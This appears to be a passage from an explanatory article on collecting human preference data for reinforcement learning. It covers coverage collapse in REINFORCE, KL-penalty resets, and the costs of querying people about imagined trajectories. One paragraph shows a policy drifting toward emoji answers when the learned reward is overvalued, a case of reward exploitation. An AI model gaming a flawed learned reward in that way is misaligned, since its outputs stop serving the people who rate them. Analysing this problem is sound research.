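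According to Kim and colleagues, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of C ln(1/ε) answers in total, where C is now the worst coverage at the start. Any method limited to pairs from the initial policy needs at least on the order of C/ε² answers in the worst case. The logarithmic rate can't continue forever with batches of a fixed size, because new data improve coverage but don't remove the noise in human judgment. In the example, coverage is almost perfect by the third round, and most of the remaining error comes from random answers.

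The first batch must also be large enough for the policy to start improving. If the initial policy produces the best kind of response once in a billion attempts, 1,600 pairs will almost certainly contain none, and nothing in the answers will point towards it. To address this, Kim and colleagues propose a second algorithm that uses an experimental design to choose informative responses before training. Its guarantee requires only two rounds and doesn't depend on C.

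In the language model experiments, on-policy DPO did better than DPO on a fixed dataset, which matches the direction of the theory's prediction. However, the theory assumes that the policy class contains the target, that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and that each round finds the best fit to its data.

### How training can destroy coverage

Ordinary policy training takes many small steps rather than finding the best fit in each round, and along the way the policy can almost stop producing the best response. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, call this coverage collapse. In their setting, the algorithm receives the true reward of each response rather than preferences, so the collapse isn't caused by an inaccurate reward model.

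For a single prompt, they measure coverage as 1 divided by the probability of an optimal response. This is the average number of attempts needed to produce one, so lower is better. They study REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that most increases average reward.

Take a prompt with one excellent response, worth 1, and one decent response, worth 0.9. The policy starts by giving the excellent response 17% of the time and the decent one 50% of the time. The other 33% is spread thinly over a huge number of worthless responses. REINFORCE raises the score of each response in proportion to

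its probability × (its reward − the average reward).

The average reward is 0.62, so the decent response's score initially rises more than twice as fast as the excellent one's, because the policy produces the decent response more often. If we follow the exact equations with very small steps, the average reward climbs from 0.62 to 0.90 while the probability of the excellent response falls from 17% to about 0.3%. That probability eventually recovers, but very slowly, because a response the policy hardly ever gives has little influence on the next step.

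Theorem 2.1 shows that the fall can be much worse. In Huang and colleagues' example, the initial policy needs at most six attempts on average to produce an optimal response. Before training brings the policy within ε of the best reward, that number becomes exponential in 1/√ε, even though the average reward increases throughout. Training then takes exponentially many steps too. This happens even with exact gradients, so larger batches of responses would not prevent it.

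A KL penalty for moving away from the initial policy doesn't help in this example either. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get within ε of the best reward. A penalty that weak noticeably restrains the policy only after the optimal response has become extremely rare.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to reset the reference policy periodically. They train with a strong KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference, then make the current policy the new reference and repeat. The policy moves only a short distance in each round but can still move far over many rounds.

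If β = 1 and training finds the exact optimum between resets, the probability of the excellent response above rises from 17% to 22% in the first round and reaches 87% after 30 rounds. Its probability never falls, because no other response has a larger multiplier, exp(reward/β). Real training only approximates this optimum, but Huang and colleagues prove convergence guarantees for several practical variants.

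Resets are riskier when the reward is learned. K exact rounds with penalty weight β give the same policy as one round with weight β/K, so resets gradually remove the protection of the original reference. In the earlier chatbot example, where emoji answers start with a probability of one in a million and β = 1, the policy gives the emoji answer 90% of the time once its learned reward reaches about 17. After ten resets, a learned reward of about 2.6 would be enough. With a learned reward, it therefore makes sense to collect new comparisons before each reset.

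Coverage collapse could also matter for preferences. If people compare only the current policy's responses, and the policy has almost stopped producing the best one, their answers can't restore it. Neither paper proves that this happens, since Kim and colleagues assume an exact fit in each round and Huang and colleagues don't study comparisons.

### Costs, dangers and unfamiliar behaviour

New trajectories are useful only if people can judge them, and judging takes a lot of time. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, one person would need about 11 hours to give the 10,000 answers used in the humanoid experiment. With half as many answers, QPA's average return on that task fell from 467 to 79. On-policy methods also need people to be available throughout training. Many language model developers use an AI judge instead, but Kim and colleagues warn that training repeatedly on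 the same judge's answers can lead to overfitting.

Some trajectories are too dangerous to produce. REGIME, RUNE and QPA can include a car crash in a comparison only after a crash has happened, at least in a simulator. ReQueST can generate one from a model of the environment, but the model must be accurate. Reddy and colleagues trained their car-racing model on random driving, which in a real car could cause the accidents the method should prevent. They suggest learning the model from safe demonstrations instead, but such a model would have to extrapolate to predict what happens in a crash.

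Other trajectories are unreachable, such as those in which the household robot goes through the locked door. The environment model could still generate them as imagined trajectories if it can represent the other side of the door.

Imagined behaviour can also be hard to understand. On the map, Reddy and colleagues got good results by letting the queries jump to any position, even unrealistic ones. In the car-racing game, the same freedom produced sequences of images that made little sense, so they had to start each query from a real state and make every later state follow from the model's predictions. This kept the queries understandable but closer to familiar behaviour.

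A person may be unable to judge even a realistic trajectory. Reddy and colleagues give the examples of managing a public transport system and choosing a sequence of drug treatments. None of the robot and game experiments described here could measure this problem, because programs computed the answers from the true reward, which made them as reliable for strange trajectories as for familiar ones. A person may guess, and the reward model will be trained on the guess like any other answer.
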